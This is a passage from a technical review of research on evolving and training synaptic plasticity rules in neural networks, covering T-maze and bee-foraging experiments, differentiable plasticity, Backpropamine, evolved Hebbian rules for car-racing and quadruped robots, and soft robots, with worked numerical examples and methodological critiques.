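Later in 2008, *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning* (Soltoggio, 2008) tested which of these mechanisms the easier tasks require. Soltoggio removed modulation and the constant D, then evolved networks with each combination of the remaining terms, A, B and C, using 30 runs per combination. Three of the seven rules, AC, BC and ABC, solved the single T-maze with the return trip. In the bee task, only the full ABC rule reached top performance across four reward schemes, two of which had variable rewards in both colours. Many of the winning networks consisted of a single neuron.

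A network can follow reward without a separate third factor if the reward input feeds the output neuron. A large reward then changes that neuron's activity, y, and with it any term in the rule that contains y. Niv and colleagues' rule already worked partly like this, since its output on landing was R − W.

The delay before the reward also affected which terms were useful. Bees did best with rules that included A, the product of presynaptic and postsynaptic activity. A bee keeps its output high while it flies towards a flower, so the output still reflects the choice when the nectar arrives. In the maze, A alone failed and C, the postsynaptic term, was the important one. Soltoggio suggests this is because the agent has to walk straight ahead after the turn, so by the time it reaches the reward its output no longer reflects which way it turned.

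A more basic objection is that an agent may not need plasticity at all. *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and Without Adaptive Synapses* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2003) compared evolved plastic networks with static recurrent ones in a food-foraging study. *Born to Learn* reports the result as roughly a tie, but the static networks could do better.

This conflicts with the T-maze results, where the static networks could also evolve recurrent connections but did much worse. Soltoggio and colleagues accept that static networks could in principle solve the mazes and say only that such solutions were harder to evolve. The tasks may explain the difference. A static network has to hold everything it has learned in its activity, which is easier for a single fact, such as whether food is safe, than for a route with two turns and a return journey.

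### Why evolution often settles on a habit

Soltoggio points out that if the reward stayed in the left arm throughout evolution, the genome would encode a left turn and selection would not favour learning. All these experiments therefore move the reward, though this is often not enough for learning to evolve.

In the single T-maze, for example, an agent that always turns right averages 60, and so does one that turns at random or changes sides after every trip. An agent with a half-formed learning rule, which changes its behaviour at the wrong times, therefore scores no higher. It may well score lower, because a weight change that alters the turn can also make the agent crash or get lost on the way home. Selection favours the agent that reliably turns right first, and any mutation towards learning then has to compete with it.

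Only half of Niv and colleagues' ten runs produced simulated bees that learned from reward. In every run, scores first jumped when bees evolved a fixed habit of not landing on bare ground. The failed runs progressed no further, and their bees ignored reward. In the successful runs, scores jumped again when eight genes reached the right settings at almost the same time. Bees with all but one or two of those settings did no better than bees with none of them.

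Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks with Novelty Search*, described this as a deceptive trap, in which the changes that raise the score soonest lead away from learning. They replaced selection by score with novelty search, which favours agents that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they collect more reward. An agent that changes arms at the wrong time scores no better than one that never changes, but it survives because its behaviour is different, and its descendants may change at the right time. Novelty search found such intermediate behaviours where selection by score missed them. Evolution may therefore fail to produce learning because of the path the search took, rather than because of a limit in the rules being searched.

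Even an agent that learns may have evolved to learn only the few things it was tested on during evolution. In the single T-maze there are just two facts to learn, and a network could switch between them but be unable to learn anything else. Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, designed a score for how broadly a network can learn. Their networks had to learn from reward and punishment which action to take in response to each stimulus. They evolved the networks on only some of the possible sets of stimulus-action pairings. The score was the share of all possible sets that a network could learn, including those not used during evolution. With four stimuli and four actions, for example, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 sets.

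They found that networks with more regular wiring tended to be better general learners, and that genomes that describe wiring with repeated patterns tended to produce such networks. This is plausibly because a network that treats all stimuli alike can learn a new pairing as easily as an old one. Like Chalmers's held-back tasks, the new sets came from the same family as those used during evolution, but the score still separates networks that learn in general from those that switch between a few stored answers.

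### Changing seasons and unreliable rewards

In *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (2019), Yaman, Iacca and colleagues wanted rules that a person could read. Their neurons are either on or off, and their reward signal is either reward or punishment. This gives eight combinations of sender state, receiver state and signal, and for each one the genome specifies whether the weight goes up, goes down or stays the same. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules of this kind, and one more gene sets the learning rate. Weights start at random values in every lifetime.

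In the main task, an agent moves around a grid with 50 green and 50 blue items. In summer it should collect green items and avoid blue ones, and in winter it should do the reverse. A trial lasts four seasons of 5,000 steps each, and the score is the number of correct items collected minus the number of incorrect ones. The evolved rules fell into a few recognizable types and performed about as well as hill climbing, a conventional method that repeatedly tries small changes to the weights and keeps the improvements.

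The agents had to unlearn a preference during their lifetimes, but fitness had been measured in both seasons during evolution, so neither season was a new condition. The reward signal also made learning easier, because a table of desired responses determined whether the agent's actions earned reward or punishment. In a second task, with prey and predators, the agent received a reward just for moving closer to the nearest prey. The tasks mostly did not require agents to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward, which is a much harder problem.

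Not every changing environment favours plasticity. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, systematically varied the environment and measured the learning rate that evolved. Their agent estimates the value of food made of several ingredients, some nutritious and some poisonous. The ingredients' values switch at random between two sets. The researchers control how much the two sets differ, how often they switch, and how noisy the reward is. The agent starts life with weights halfway between the two sets.

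Evolved learning rates rose with the difference between the sets and fell as the reward became noisier. As switches became more frequent, the learning rate first rose, because the agent had less time to adjust, and then fell to zero. It also fell to about zero when the sets were similar and the reward was very noisy.

A simplified case shows why not learning can be the best policy. Suppose a single ingredient is worth either 1 or −1, and the agent's loss is the square of its error. An agent that always predicts 0 loses 1 at every step. An agent that predicts the last value it saw loses nothing if the value hasn't changed and 4 if it has. Copying is therefore better only if the value changes on fewer than a quarter of steps. When it changes more often, the fixed behavior that counts as a trap in the novelty-search experiments is the right policy, and a static agent at the end of a run may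 be a sign that evolution has succeeded.

The form of the rule was less stable than one might expect. Evolution could choose eight coefficients, four of them multiplied by reward. When the agent had to predict the food's value, the rule came out as

Δw = η × x × (R − y)

whatever the settings of the environment. This is the delta rule yet again, with reward as the target. When the agent had only to decide whether to eat, a small change to the task, a clearly different rule evolved, with separate reward thresholds for food it accepted and food it refused.

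Giannakakis and colleagues then attached the plastic layer to a static network that steered a moving agent, and evolved the two together. In one agent, the learned weights had the wrong sign, giving good food a negative value and poison a positive one. The agent still foraged well, because the steering network had evolved to treat negative values as good. Working out what such an agent has learned to value therefore requires examining the static network as well as the plastic weights.

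### Standard rules with evolved wiring

All the work so far searches for the rule. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, the 2026 paper that evolves wiring instead, takes three textbook rules and multiplies each by the current reward r. The simplest is

Δw = η × β × r × x × y

where β is a constant that scales the reward. The others are a reward-gated version of Oja's rule and one of the BCM rule, in which a connection strengthens only if the receiving neuron's activity exceeds a threshold that follows its recent average. The weights start at random and change during an episode, and the total reward decides which wirings survive. The outer search is NEAT, an established method that normally evolves wiring and weights together.

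On four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk, the combination scored higher and more consistently than NEAT alone. It was competitive with strong reinforcement-learning methods on several of them.

The paper also proves a bound on regret, the total loss over all rounds of the search minus the loss of the best single choice of wiring and weights in hindsight. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But the proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the search has access to the loss of every candidate wiring in every round, and it replaces NEAT's selection with a simpler scheme. It also assumes much of what needs to be shown about a plasticity rule, that it moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss.

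What earns reward stays the same throughout each of the four tasks, so they don't test whether an agent can adapt when it changes. In the standard version of the pole-balancing task, the reward is 1 at every step until the pole falls, so multiplying by it changes nothing and the three-factor rule behaves just like a plain Hebbian rule.

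## Plasticity trained by gradient descent, from 2016

Evolutionary search gets slow as the number of parameters grows, and Floreano and Urzelai's robots had only 144 connections. Gradient descent can train millions of parameters because it uses the errors in an episode to calculate which direction to adjust each one. In 2016, Thomas Miconi showed that this calculation also works for Hebbian connections. Two years later, Miconi and colleagues used the method, which they called differentiable plasticity, to train networks with about two million parameters.

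### How the gradient reaches a plasticity coefficient

The effective weight of a connection is w + α × Hebb, its fixed weight plus a scaled trace of recent joint activity. In the simplest version, the trace is a running average:

Hebb_new = η × x × y + (1 − η) × Hebb

For example, a connection might have w = 0.2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, with the sending neuron held at 1 and the receiving neuron at 0.8.

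| Step | Trace | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.152 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.152 = 0.276 |

If the activity continued, the trace would level off at 0.8 and the effective weight at 0.6. If the activity stopped, the trace would lose a tenth of its value at every step and the effective weight would gradually return to 0.2.

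For longer memories, Miconi and colleagues replaced the running average with a version of Oja's rule:

Hebb_new = Hebb + η × y × (x − y × Hebb)

With the same activities, the trace goes to 0.08 and then to 0.155, and eventually settles at 1.25.

Gradient descent adjusts w, α and the rate η, all of which persist from one lifetime to the next. Each connection has its own w and α, but the whole network shares one η.

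An error can change α because α affects what the connection adds to the receiving neuron's input, which is (w + α × Hebb) × x. A small increase in w changes this amount by x times the increase, while a small increase in α changes it by Hebb × x times the increase. After the second step in the example, Hebb × x is 0.152. At the start of the episode the trace is zero, so α makes no difference. The gradient for α therefore depends on the trace left by earlier activity in the episode. If a stronger input would have reduced the error and the trace and x are both positive, α goes up. If the trace pushed the output the wrong way, α goes down, possibly below zero.

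A change in α also affects later outputs indirectly, because it alters the receiving neuron's activity, which enters the next trace. Backpropagation accounts for both the direct and indirect effects by working back through every step of the episode. Standard software does this automatically, and Miconi and colleagues needed only a few extra lines of code to make an ordinary recurrent network plastic.

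### Memorizing patterns and pictures

In their first experiment, each episode showed the network five random patterns of 1,000 elements, each 1 or −1. Each pattern appeared three times, for ten steps at a time. The network then saw one of the patterns with half of its elements blanked out and had to fill them in. The network had one neuron per element and one extra neuron with a constant output. Every connection had a trained w and a trained α, for a total of 2,004,002 parameters.

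In all ten runs, the share of wrong elements fell below 1% within about 200 episodes. The patterns were new in each episode, so the fixed weights could not have stored them.

This task suits Hebbian connections especially well. While a pattern is shown, each neuron's activity equals its element of the pattern, so the traces record which elements agree with each other. Suppose for simplicity that all connections have the same α. When half of a pattern is shown again, the input to a blank neuron is a sum of the stored patterns' values for that neuron, each weighted by the pattern's overlap with the visible half (agreements minus disagreements). The correct pattern agrees with all 500 visible elements, while an unrelated random pattern agrees with only about half, for a typical overlap of about 22, so the correct pattern easily outweighs it. John Hopfield had built networks of this kind by hand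 in 1982, and Miconi and colleagues chose the task partly to check that gradient descent could find a solution already known to work.

Static recurrent networks did badly because they have to hold the patterns in their activity. Miconi and colleagues could not get one to solve the full task, so they cut it down to two patterns of 50 elements, shown for three steps each, and gave the static networks 2,000 extra neurons. Even then, an ordinary recurrent network made almost no progress. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its units store and discard, solved the small task imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes. A plastic network of 51 neurons got its error below 0.01 within 2,000 episodes, with 5,202 trained weights and coefficients, far fewer than the LSTM. Hebbian networks are known to be good at this task, so the comparison is weak evidence about other tasks.

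Photographs were harder because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and have graded values. Each episode showed three greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and then one of them with its top or bottom half missing. The trained network reconstructed pictures not used in training.

After training, connections from neighbouring pixels had high positive plasticity coefficients, since such pixels usually match. Wide bands of negative coefficients around the middle of the picture made a pixel do the opposite of what the recorded correlation implied. Miconi and colleagues suggest that these bands clear away activity left over from earlier pictures. The bands follow the line between the top and bottom halves, and the missing half was always one of these. So gradient descent had put information about the test into the coefficients, as well as a general ability to memorize pictures.

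### Fast weights

Adding a quickly changing part to each weight is an older idea than differentiable plasticity. Jürgen Schmidhuber studied networks of this kind in 1993, and Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues revived them in 2016 under the name fast weights. As Miconi and colleagues explain, such a network has ordinary trained weights and a Hebbian part that grows and decays by a fixed formula. Gradient descent trains the ordinary weights, which influence what activity the Hebbian part records. The experimenter chooses a single setting for how strongly all the connections change.

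When all connections share the same plasticity coefficient, the network tends to recall whatever recently accompanied a similar input. The voting described above applies, but older patterns count for less because their traces have decayed. Separate coefficients allow other arrangements, such as connections that don't change at all or that work against the recorded correlation.

Miconi and colleagues tested whether separate coefficients help by training a version in which all connections shared a single α. This version is close to a fast-weights network, but somewhat better than usual because gradient descent still chose the shared α and the rate η. Over ten runs on the photographs, the networks with separate coefficients performed better. They also had about twice as many trained parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Schmidhuber and others also built networks that compute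 every weight change themselves, with no Hebbian formula. These networks are even more flexible, but the outer optimizer has much more to find.

### Handwritten characters and a hidden reward

Plasticity has a smaller role in the character-recognition test, where only the connections into the output layer change. When an example appears with its label, the label activates the correct output, and Oja's rule strengthens the connections from that character's visual features to that output.

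The 98.3% accuracy has a margin of ±0.8 points. Matching Networks, which compares the new character with the labelled examples and changes no weights, had reached 98.1%. MAML, which runs ordinary gradient descent during the episode, had reached 98.7%, and the much larger SNAIL network 99.1%. Plasticity was competitive but hardly necessary, because many simple ways of attaching labels work once the fixed layers have learned to tell characters apart.

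The maze task demands more of plasticity. The maze is a grid of 9 by 9 squares with 16 wall blocks, and its layout never changes. One open square, different in each episode, gives a reward of 10 when the agent steps on it. The agent then restarts at a random square and has to find its way back, as often as it can in 250 steps. It sees only the nine squares around it and cannot see the reward. It can tell that it has hit the right square when it receives the reward as an input at the next step.

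This task has no correct output to compare with, so the outer optimizer was Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a reinforcement-learning method. A2C makes an action more likely when more reward follows than the network predicted, and it adjusts w and α by gradient descent. Across 15 runs for each kind of network, those with separate α coefficients collected clearly more reward than static networks. Networks with one shared α also got stuck at a low level, so plastic connections alone were not enough in this task.

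### Letting the network control its own plasticity

In all these networks the trace keeps recording, whether or not anything worth remembering has happened. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, let the network itself decide when to record, as Soltoggio and colleagues' evolved modulatory neurons had done. One output of the network, M(t), takes the place of the fixed rate:

Hebb_new = clip(Hebb + M(t) × x × y)

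Here "clip" keeps the trace between −1 and 1. Gradient descent trains the weights that produce M(t) along with everything else.

Like the simple three-factor rule, this formula has trouble with rewards that arrive after the activity that earned them has ended. A second version therefore keeps an eligibility trace, E, a short-lived record of which connections were recently active:

E_new = (1 − η) × E + η × x × y

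Hebb_new = clip(Hebb + M(t) × E)

If η is 0.1 and the two neurons have activities of 1 and 0.8 for one step, E is 0.08 after that step. After three more steps without activity, it decays to 0.058. If M(t) is then 0.5, the Hebbian trace increases by 0.029, and if M(t) is −0.5, it decreases by the same amount. This mechanism is modeled on dopamine, which in several animal experiments affected connections that had been active up to about a second before it arrived.

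In the task where modulation mattered most, each episode began with four new random 20-bit cues, one of which was the target. On each trial, the network saw two cues in a row and had to answer whether either was the target. It received 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and had about 15 trials per episode to work out which cue was the target. Over ten runs per method, both kinds of modulated network learned the task, while static networks and unmodulated plastic networks failed.

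Unmodulated plastic networks did learn from reward in an easier version of the task, which used the same four 4-bit cues in every episode, though they learned a little more slowly than modulated ones. Miconi and colleagues suggest that the original task is difficult for unmodulated networks because it requires memorizing complicated new cues and their link to reward at the same time.

The trained networks also used reward in different ways. In one successful run, M(t) tended to go negative after a positive reward, and in another it did the opposite. In other runs, M(t) had a burst in one direction followed by a burst in the other. Although the outer objective and the rewarded behaviour were the same in every run, it was impossible to tell from M(t) alone whether the network had just done well.

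In the largest test, networks had to predict each next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of ordinary text with 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. Miconi and colleagues added plasticity to LSTMs and reduced the number of units so that the plastic networks had about as many trained parameters as the static ones, or fewer. They scored the networks by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that a network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

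| Network | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM, static | 104.26 |
| Small LSTM, plastic | 103.80 |
| Small LSTM, modulated | 102.65 |
| Small LSTM, modulated with eligibility trace | 102.48 |
| Large LSTM, static | 62.48 |
| Large LSTM, modulated | 61.44 |

The small networks had 4.8 million parameters and the large ones about 24 million. Most of the differences among the small networks were statistically significant over 16 runs, though the gain from the eligibility trace narrowly missed the usual threshold. In both sizes, the best plastic network improved on the static one by about 1.7%, a real but modest gain compared with those on tasks that static networks could not learn at all. Plasticity had less to add here because an LSTM already has a good memory for recent words and the test text was of the same kind as the training text.

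### A task that the outer search had never scored

A network tested on a new picture, set of cues or reward location is still performing a task on which the outer optimizer trained it. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) used a more demanding test by withholding a whole task from that training.

In each trial, a network received two stimuli in sequence, each either 0 or 1, and then had to output 0 or 1. There are 16 possible rules for turning two such stimuli into an answer, and each rule is one task. A network spent its lifetime of 400 trials on a single task and had to learn the rule from feedback. The withheld task was to indicate whether the two stimuli were the same. Miconi also removed the opposite task, indicating whether they differed, because a network could otherwise have evolved the comparison and then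 just flipped its answer. That left 14 tasks for training.

The other 14 tasks are linearly separable, like all of Chalmers's, but the two withheld tasks, "same" and "different", are not. Miconi's test therefore required combining the stimuli in a way that no training task had.

Each connection again combined a fixed weight with a plastic part, but Miconi did not use gradient descent as the outer optimizer because he judged it infeasible to trace errors back through a lifetime of 20,000 time steps. He instead used an evolution strategy, with 500 networks per generation for 1,000 generations, to adjust the fixed weights and plasticity coefficients of a 70-neuron network.

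The plasticity rule itself was a known one, node perturbation. Occasionally a neuron receives a small random jolt, and the connection's eligibility trace records the jolt multiplied by the sending neuron's activity. After the network answers, the rule multiplies the trace by the reward, which is minus the error. Suppose the sending neuron's activity is 1. In one trial a jolt of +0.3 comes before an error of 0.2, and in another a jolt of −0.3 comes before an error of 0.8. Leaving out the learning rate and the decay, the weight changes are 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06 and −0.3 × −0.8 = +0.24. The net change is +0.18, because the upward jolt went with the smaller error. If the errors had been equal, the changes would have cancelled. A constant reward therefore causes no drift on average, whereas it does under the reward-gated Hebbian rule in the pole-balancing task.

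Across six runs, the evolved networks learned the withheld task within their 400 trials. Networks at the start of evolution, with random fixed weights and equal plasticity everywhere, showed little sign of learning. When Miconi withheld easier tasks instead, such as reporting the first stimulus, the networks learned them much more readily, sometimes better than the tasks they had evolved on.

He then took the system apart:

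- Without plasticity, networks failed on the training tasks as well as on a withheld one, even though he had chosen an easier task to withhold. Doubling the number of neurons didn't help.
- With plasticity only among 10 of the neurons, networks still learned the withheld task, though less smoothly. That leaves 100 plastic connections, so the advantage of plasticity is not just a matter of having thousands of extra places to store things.
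- Without evolution, a network that went through 1,000 tasks in one very long lifetime remained at chance on the withheld task. Plasticity and reward were not enough by themselves.

One run suggests that the evolved network started life with a good part of what it needed for the new task, and then learned how to use it. The evolved fixed weights ranged from −1.60 to 1.77. After a lifetime of learning the task, the plastic parts ranged from −0.11 to 0.11. Since the largest plasticity coefficient was 1.83, learning had changed no effective weight by more than about 0.2. Miconi also tried to decode from the neurons' activity whether the two stimuli matched. This worked reliably in evolved networks but not in unevolved ones, although no training task had required the comparison. Lifetime learning mainly made the match signal steadier around the moment of the answer.

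The tasks are also very small. They have only four possible pairs of stimuli, so they cannot show that a network would apply the rule to new stimuli, and Miconi describes them as closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning to learn. He built into the plasticity rule that errors should make their causes less likely, and the feedback kept this meaning in every task, including the withheld one.

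### Learning an order and joining two lists

In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2025), Miconi and Kay used modulated plasticity of the Backpropamine kind, but their network received feedback only as an input, with no such built-in effect. The task was to discover a hidden ranking, as in Levine and colleagues' later AutoHebb experiments. Each episode used new random 15-bit items. For 20 trials, the network saw pairs of neighbours in the ranking, such as B and C, picked one, and was told whether it had picked the higher-ranked one. Ten more trials then tested it on all kinds of pairs, including non-neighbours.

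The trained networks ranked the new items well. They did better on items far apart in the ranking than on neighbours, although they had seen only neighbours in the first 20 trials. Monkeys and people show the same pattern. As with AutoHebb, though, the training episodes had included distant pairs of other items.

Joining two lists differed more from the training. The network learned A to D in ten trials, then separately learned E to H in ten more. It then had four trials showing that D ranks above E. Over 2,000 repetitions with new items, each with a single test trial, it generally ordered pairs from different lists correctly, for example by choosing B over G. It was weak on the pairs right next to the join, especially C and D. In a control condition, the network saw E and F again instead of D and E. It then did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E, because E was at the top of its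 list and C was near the bottom of its list.

Miconi and Kay (2023), in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, an earlier version of the study, worked out how a network does this. Each trial has four time steps:

1. The two items enter through input weights that are nearly opposite to each other, so the network's activity represents the first item minus the second.
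2. The plastic connections turn this into a position on a scale, which decides the answer. At the same time, the network reactivates a recoded version of both items and of any items that it has previously seen paired with them.
3. The feedback arrives. M(t) has the same sign whether the answer was right or wrong, and the resulting weight changes tie the two items together so that each will reactivate the other in future.
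4. M(t) now depends on the feedback, and the weight changes move all the reactivated items up or down the scale.

When the network wrongly chooses E over D, for example, D moves up and E moves down. C also moves up, because it was once paired with D, and F moves down with E. If the network has never seen C and D together, C stays where it is.

In two of 30 training runs, gradient descent found a simpler method, in which feedback changes only what the network has learned about the items on display. These networks scored slightly lower on the ordinary training task but failed at joining lists, which was not part of training. Both kinds of network chose the item they ranked higher, so the difference was one of ability rather than goal.

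Miconi and Kay never trained the networks on list joining as such, but the training may have included something similar. A list of eight has seven neighbouring pairs, and if the pairs come up at random, any particular pair stays unseen for the first 19 trials about 5% of the time. Some training episodes must therefore have contained two separate stretches of a list that were joined late. Gradient descent could have favoured reactivation because it helped in those episodes.

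Inferring an order does not itself require a trained plasticity rule. Yang and Maass (2026), in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, obtained it from a single neuron with a rule they wrote down by hand. The neuron's output for an item is that item's estimated rank. When the neuron learns that item j ranks above item i, and its output for j is not already higher by a set margin, the weights change by

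Δw = η × (a_j − a_i)

where a_j and a_i are the input patterns for the two items. This raises the output for j and lowers it for i. On a list of ten items, with information about neighbours only, the neuron needed 93.6 such corrections on average before its ranking was right throughout. The rule works as long as the patterns for different items overlap little. It also reproduces the finding that people and monkeys do best on pairs that include the top or bottom item, since corrections push those two items in only one direction.

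A network can therefore infer that A ranks above C, after learning that A ranks above B and B above C, without having acquired a sophisticated way of learning. In Miconi and Kay's networks, gradient descent mainly added speed and the reactivation of absent items. It also had to produce a way of using the feedback, whereas Yang and Maass built one into their rule.

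## Learning rules evolved for randomly initialized networks, from 2020

In Miconi's withheld-task experiment, a network's fixed weights already held much of what it needed when its lifetime began. Najarro and Risi, like Floreano and Urzelai, instead started every lifetime with random weights and evolved the plasticity rules. But their networks had up to 91,328 plastic connections, each with its own rule.

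### The procedure

The search uses the two loops already described, with 200 noisy copies of the rule coefficients per generation for the car-racing task and 500 for the walking robot. Each copy gets a network whose plastic weights start at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. After every timestep, each plastic connection changes its weight by its own version of the ABCD rule:

Δw = η × (A × x × y + B × x + C × y + D)

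The A term is Hebb's product, as before. The B term changes the weight whenever the sending neuron is active, and the C term does so whenever the receiving neuron is active. The D term changes the weight by the same amount at every step, even if both neurons are silent.

For a connection with η = 0.1, A = 1, B = −0.5, C = 0.2 and D = 0.1, and activities of 0.5 in the sending neuron and 0.8 in the receiving neuron, the four terms are 0.4, −0.25, 0.16 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.41, so the weight rises by 0.041. If the receiving neuron's activity then drops to zero, only the B and D terms remain, and the weight falls by 0.015. Hebb's plain rule would leave the weight unchanged in this second case.

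The coefficients start at random values between 0 and 1. After scoring every lifetime, the evolution strategy updates h, the whole list of them, by

h_new = h + (α / nσ) × Σ F_i × ε_i

where F_i is the score of copy i and the other symbols are as before. Suppose there are only two copies and one coefficient, which stands at 0.5. One copy carries noise of +1 and the other −1, so with σ = 0.1 they try the values 0.6 and 0.4. The first does better, and after rescaling the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1. With α = 0.01, the coefficient moves by 0.01 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.05, to 0.55. In the real search α starts at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, and both shrink slightly with every generation.

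One version of the paper gives a different formula, which multiplies each score by the whole altered list, h + σε_i, instead of the noise alone. If the scores average zero, the h parts cancel and the two formulas differ only by a constant factor. Otherwise, every coefficient would also grow or shrink in proportion to its own size. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Najarro and Risi's paper, found another mistake in the submitted formula, which drew fresh noise for the update. The reviewer found no error in the code.

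Neither the car nor the walking robot receives any reward during its lifetime. The robot's inputs include its own velocity, which gives it some indirect information about how well it is walking, but it receives no signal that faster is better. If the learning rules use this information, it is because evolution favoured rules that did.

### Driving from pixels

In the car-racing task, the network receives an 84-by-84-pixel colour image and controls steering, acceleration and braking. The program generates a new track for each lifetime. The car loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1,000 points in total if it visits every tile of the track, so a full lap in 800 frames scores 920.

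The image-processing layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over the image to pick out local features. Their weights stay fixed during a lifetime. Each filter acts at many places in the image at once, so it has no single sending and receiving activity to put into the rule. Evolution set 456,640 coefficients for the plastic connections.

Over 100 lifetimes, the best plastic network averaged 872 ± 11 and the best static one 711 ± 16. The plastic network's consistency is impressive because it started each lifetime with new random weights.

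Static networks can score much higher than 711, which makes the comparison less favourable to plasticity than it looks. Najarro and Risi quote 865 ± 159 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that trains fixed weights by gradient descent, and 914 ± 15 for a system with an attention mechanism. The result shows an advantage only over static networks trained by this evolution strategy. The strategy may find good rules more easily than good weights in this task.

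They also tried simpler rules, this time with random filters that evolution did not adjust. A rule with only the A term failed. All the versions with more terms solved the task, and so did a static network.

### The walking robot and the third body

The quadruped has eight motorized joints. The plastic network had 61,440 evolved coefficients, and the static network had 12,288 evolved weights. The score was the average distance walked by two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. A third body, with a damaged left front leg, was not used during evolution.

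The static network walked further on both familiar bodies. On the unfamiliar one, the plastic network kept 43% of its intact distance (452 ± 95 units against 1,051) and the static network only 4% (68 ± 56 against 1,604). (Another version of the paper has somewhat different figures for the plastic networks, including 870 for the car, 1,205 for the intact robot and 471 for the unfamiliar damage. The order stays the same.)

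Najarro and Risi suggest two reasons why the plastic network scores lower on familiar bodies. It needs time to learn in every lifetime, and evolution has to tune five times as many parameters. The first reason can't explain much of the gap if the network learns as quickly as their next experiment indicates.

### What the weights do during a lifetime

In that experiment, they stopped all weight changes after a set number of timesteps and measured how well the robot did with the weights it had reached. It needed only 30 to 80 steps of a 1,000-step lifetime to reach weights that worked well when frozen. (One reviewer read a plot in the submitted paper as showing 100 to 200 steps.) Settling in 30 to 80 steps would take up less than a tenth of the robot's lifetime, while the static network's lead on the intact body was over a third of the distance that network covered.

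Two further tests interfered with a robot that was already walking:

- Najarro and Risi forced all its outputs to their maximum for 100 steps, which froze the robot in place. It was walking well again about 50 steps after they released it.
- They set a third of the weights to zero for one step. Ten steps later, the pattern of weights looked much as it had before, and after a brief dip the robot walked on.

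In the plastic network, the rules keep rebuilding lost weights from the network's activity, just as they build weights from random values at the start. A static network could not restore them. The robot also did about as well when the starting weights came from a normal distribution instead of the uniform distribution used during evolution.

Najarro and Risi had expected this. They hypothesized that good rules create an attractor, a region of possible weight settings that the network moves towards from almost any starting point. They looked for one using principal component analysis, which summarizes thousands of changing weights by the few combinations that vary most. The car's weights stayed on a U-shaped surface, while the quadruped's followed a curve that kept oscillating without settling at one point. When they replaced the evolved coefficients with random ones, the weights showed no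 visible structure in either task.

A reviewer asked whether the network relaxes to the same weights every time, which would make the rules an indirect way of storing weights. The D term could allow this. If A, B and C are zero, the weight changes in one direction at a fixed rate whatever the robot senses, and that direction is set by evolution. Stored weights would explain recovery from damage to the weights as well as learning does. The third body is harder to explain this way, since the stored weights would have to suit a body that was never used to evaluate fitness during evolution.

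The same reviewer proposed evolving the starting weights together with the rules, to see whether the combination would keep the static network's high scores without losing flexibility. When Najarro and Risi tried this, the quadruped trained no faster, and in the car task one of three runs stalled below 100 points while the other two reached at least 800. They attribute this to the evolution strategy having a harder search when it must find both weights and rules. The training curves don't show whether the networks stayed flexible.

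### How far to trust the damaged-leg result

The margins come from 100 repeated lifetimes of the best performer on each body, all from one evolutionary run. They leave out the differences between runs, which were large for the plastic networks on the unfamiliar third body. If Najarro and Risi chose the best plastic network for that body by its score there, then 452 is too optimistic, because someone building a robot would have to choose a network before the damage happened. They made the same kind of choice for the static networks, but choosing the best network raises the score more when results vary more.

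The paper gives the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. In every run, both kinds of network could walk with the familiar bodies, but no static network could walk with the unfamiliar one.

"Could walk" here means moving steadily away from the start for at least 100 units. A plastic robot that covered a tenth of its usual distance would therefore count as having solved the task. The average of 452 is well above this threshold, but we would learn little from counting solved runs.

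A reviewer pointed out that the two damaged bodies are essentially the same up to a symmetry. The new body was therefore close to a mirror image of one used during evolution. This symmetry doesn't help a static network, because nothing makes its weights symmetrical. But it does mean that the rules faced a familiar type of damage in a new place, rather than a new type such as the loss of two legs. Najarro and Risi expected that reliable generalization would require evolving the rules on many bodies with random damage.

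The gap is large enough that these limitations do not invalidate the result, which is promising but based on only a few evolved networks. Later groups tested the method on other bodies with more runs.

### Soft robots

Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, applied the method to simulated robots made of elastic squares, each of which expands or contracts on a signal from the network. They used two bodies, a ten-square "biped" with two legs and a "worm" of seven squares in a row. Each body had a poor, medium or rich set of sensors, and the group evolved controllers ten times for each of the six combinations.

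Every connection again had its own A, B, C and D, but all shared a learning rate of 0.01, and the weights started at zero. Hebb's plain rule could never change these weights, because every neuron after the inputs is silent when the weights are zero, which makes the product of the two activities zero. The B and D terms make the first weight changes. Starting from random weights instead made no significant difference.

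The robots had 60 seconds to cross hilly ground, with new hills at every evaluation, and were scored on their average speed. The control was a static network of the same layout, without recurrent connections. Robots with plastic networks were significantly faster in three of the six combinations, including both bodies with the poorest sensors, and about equal in the other three. The pattern was the same on ten sets of hills that evolution had not used, so static networks had no particular trouble with new hills of a familiar kind.

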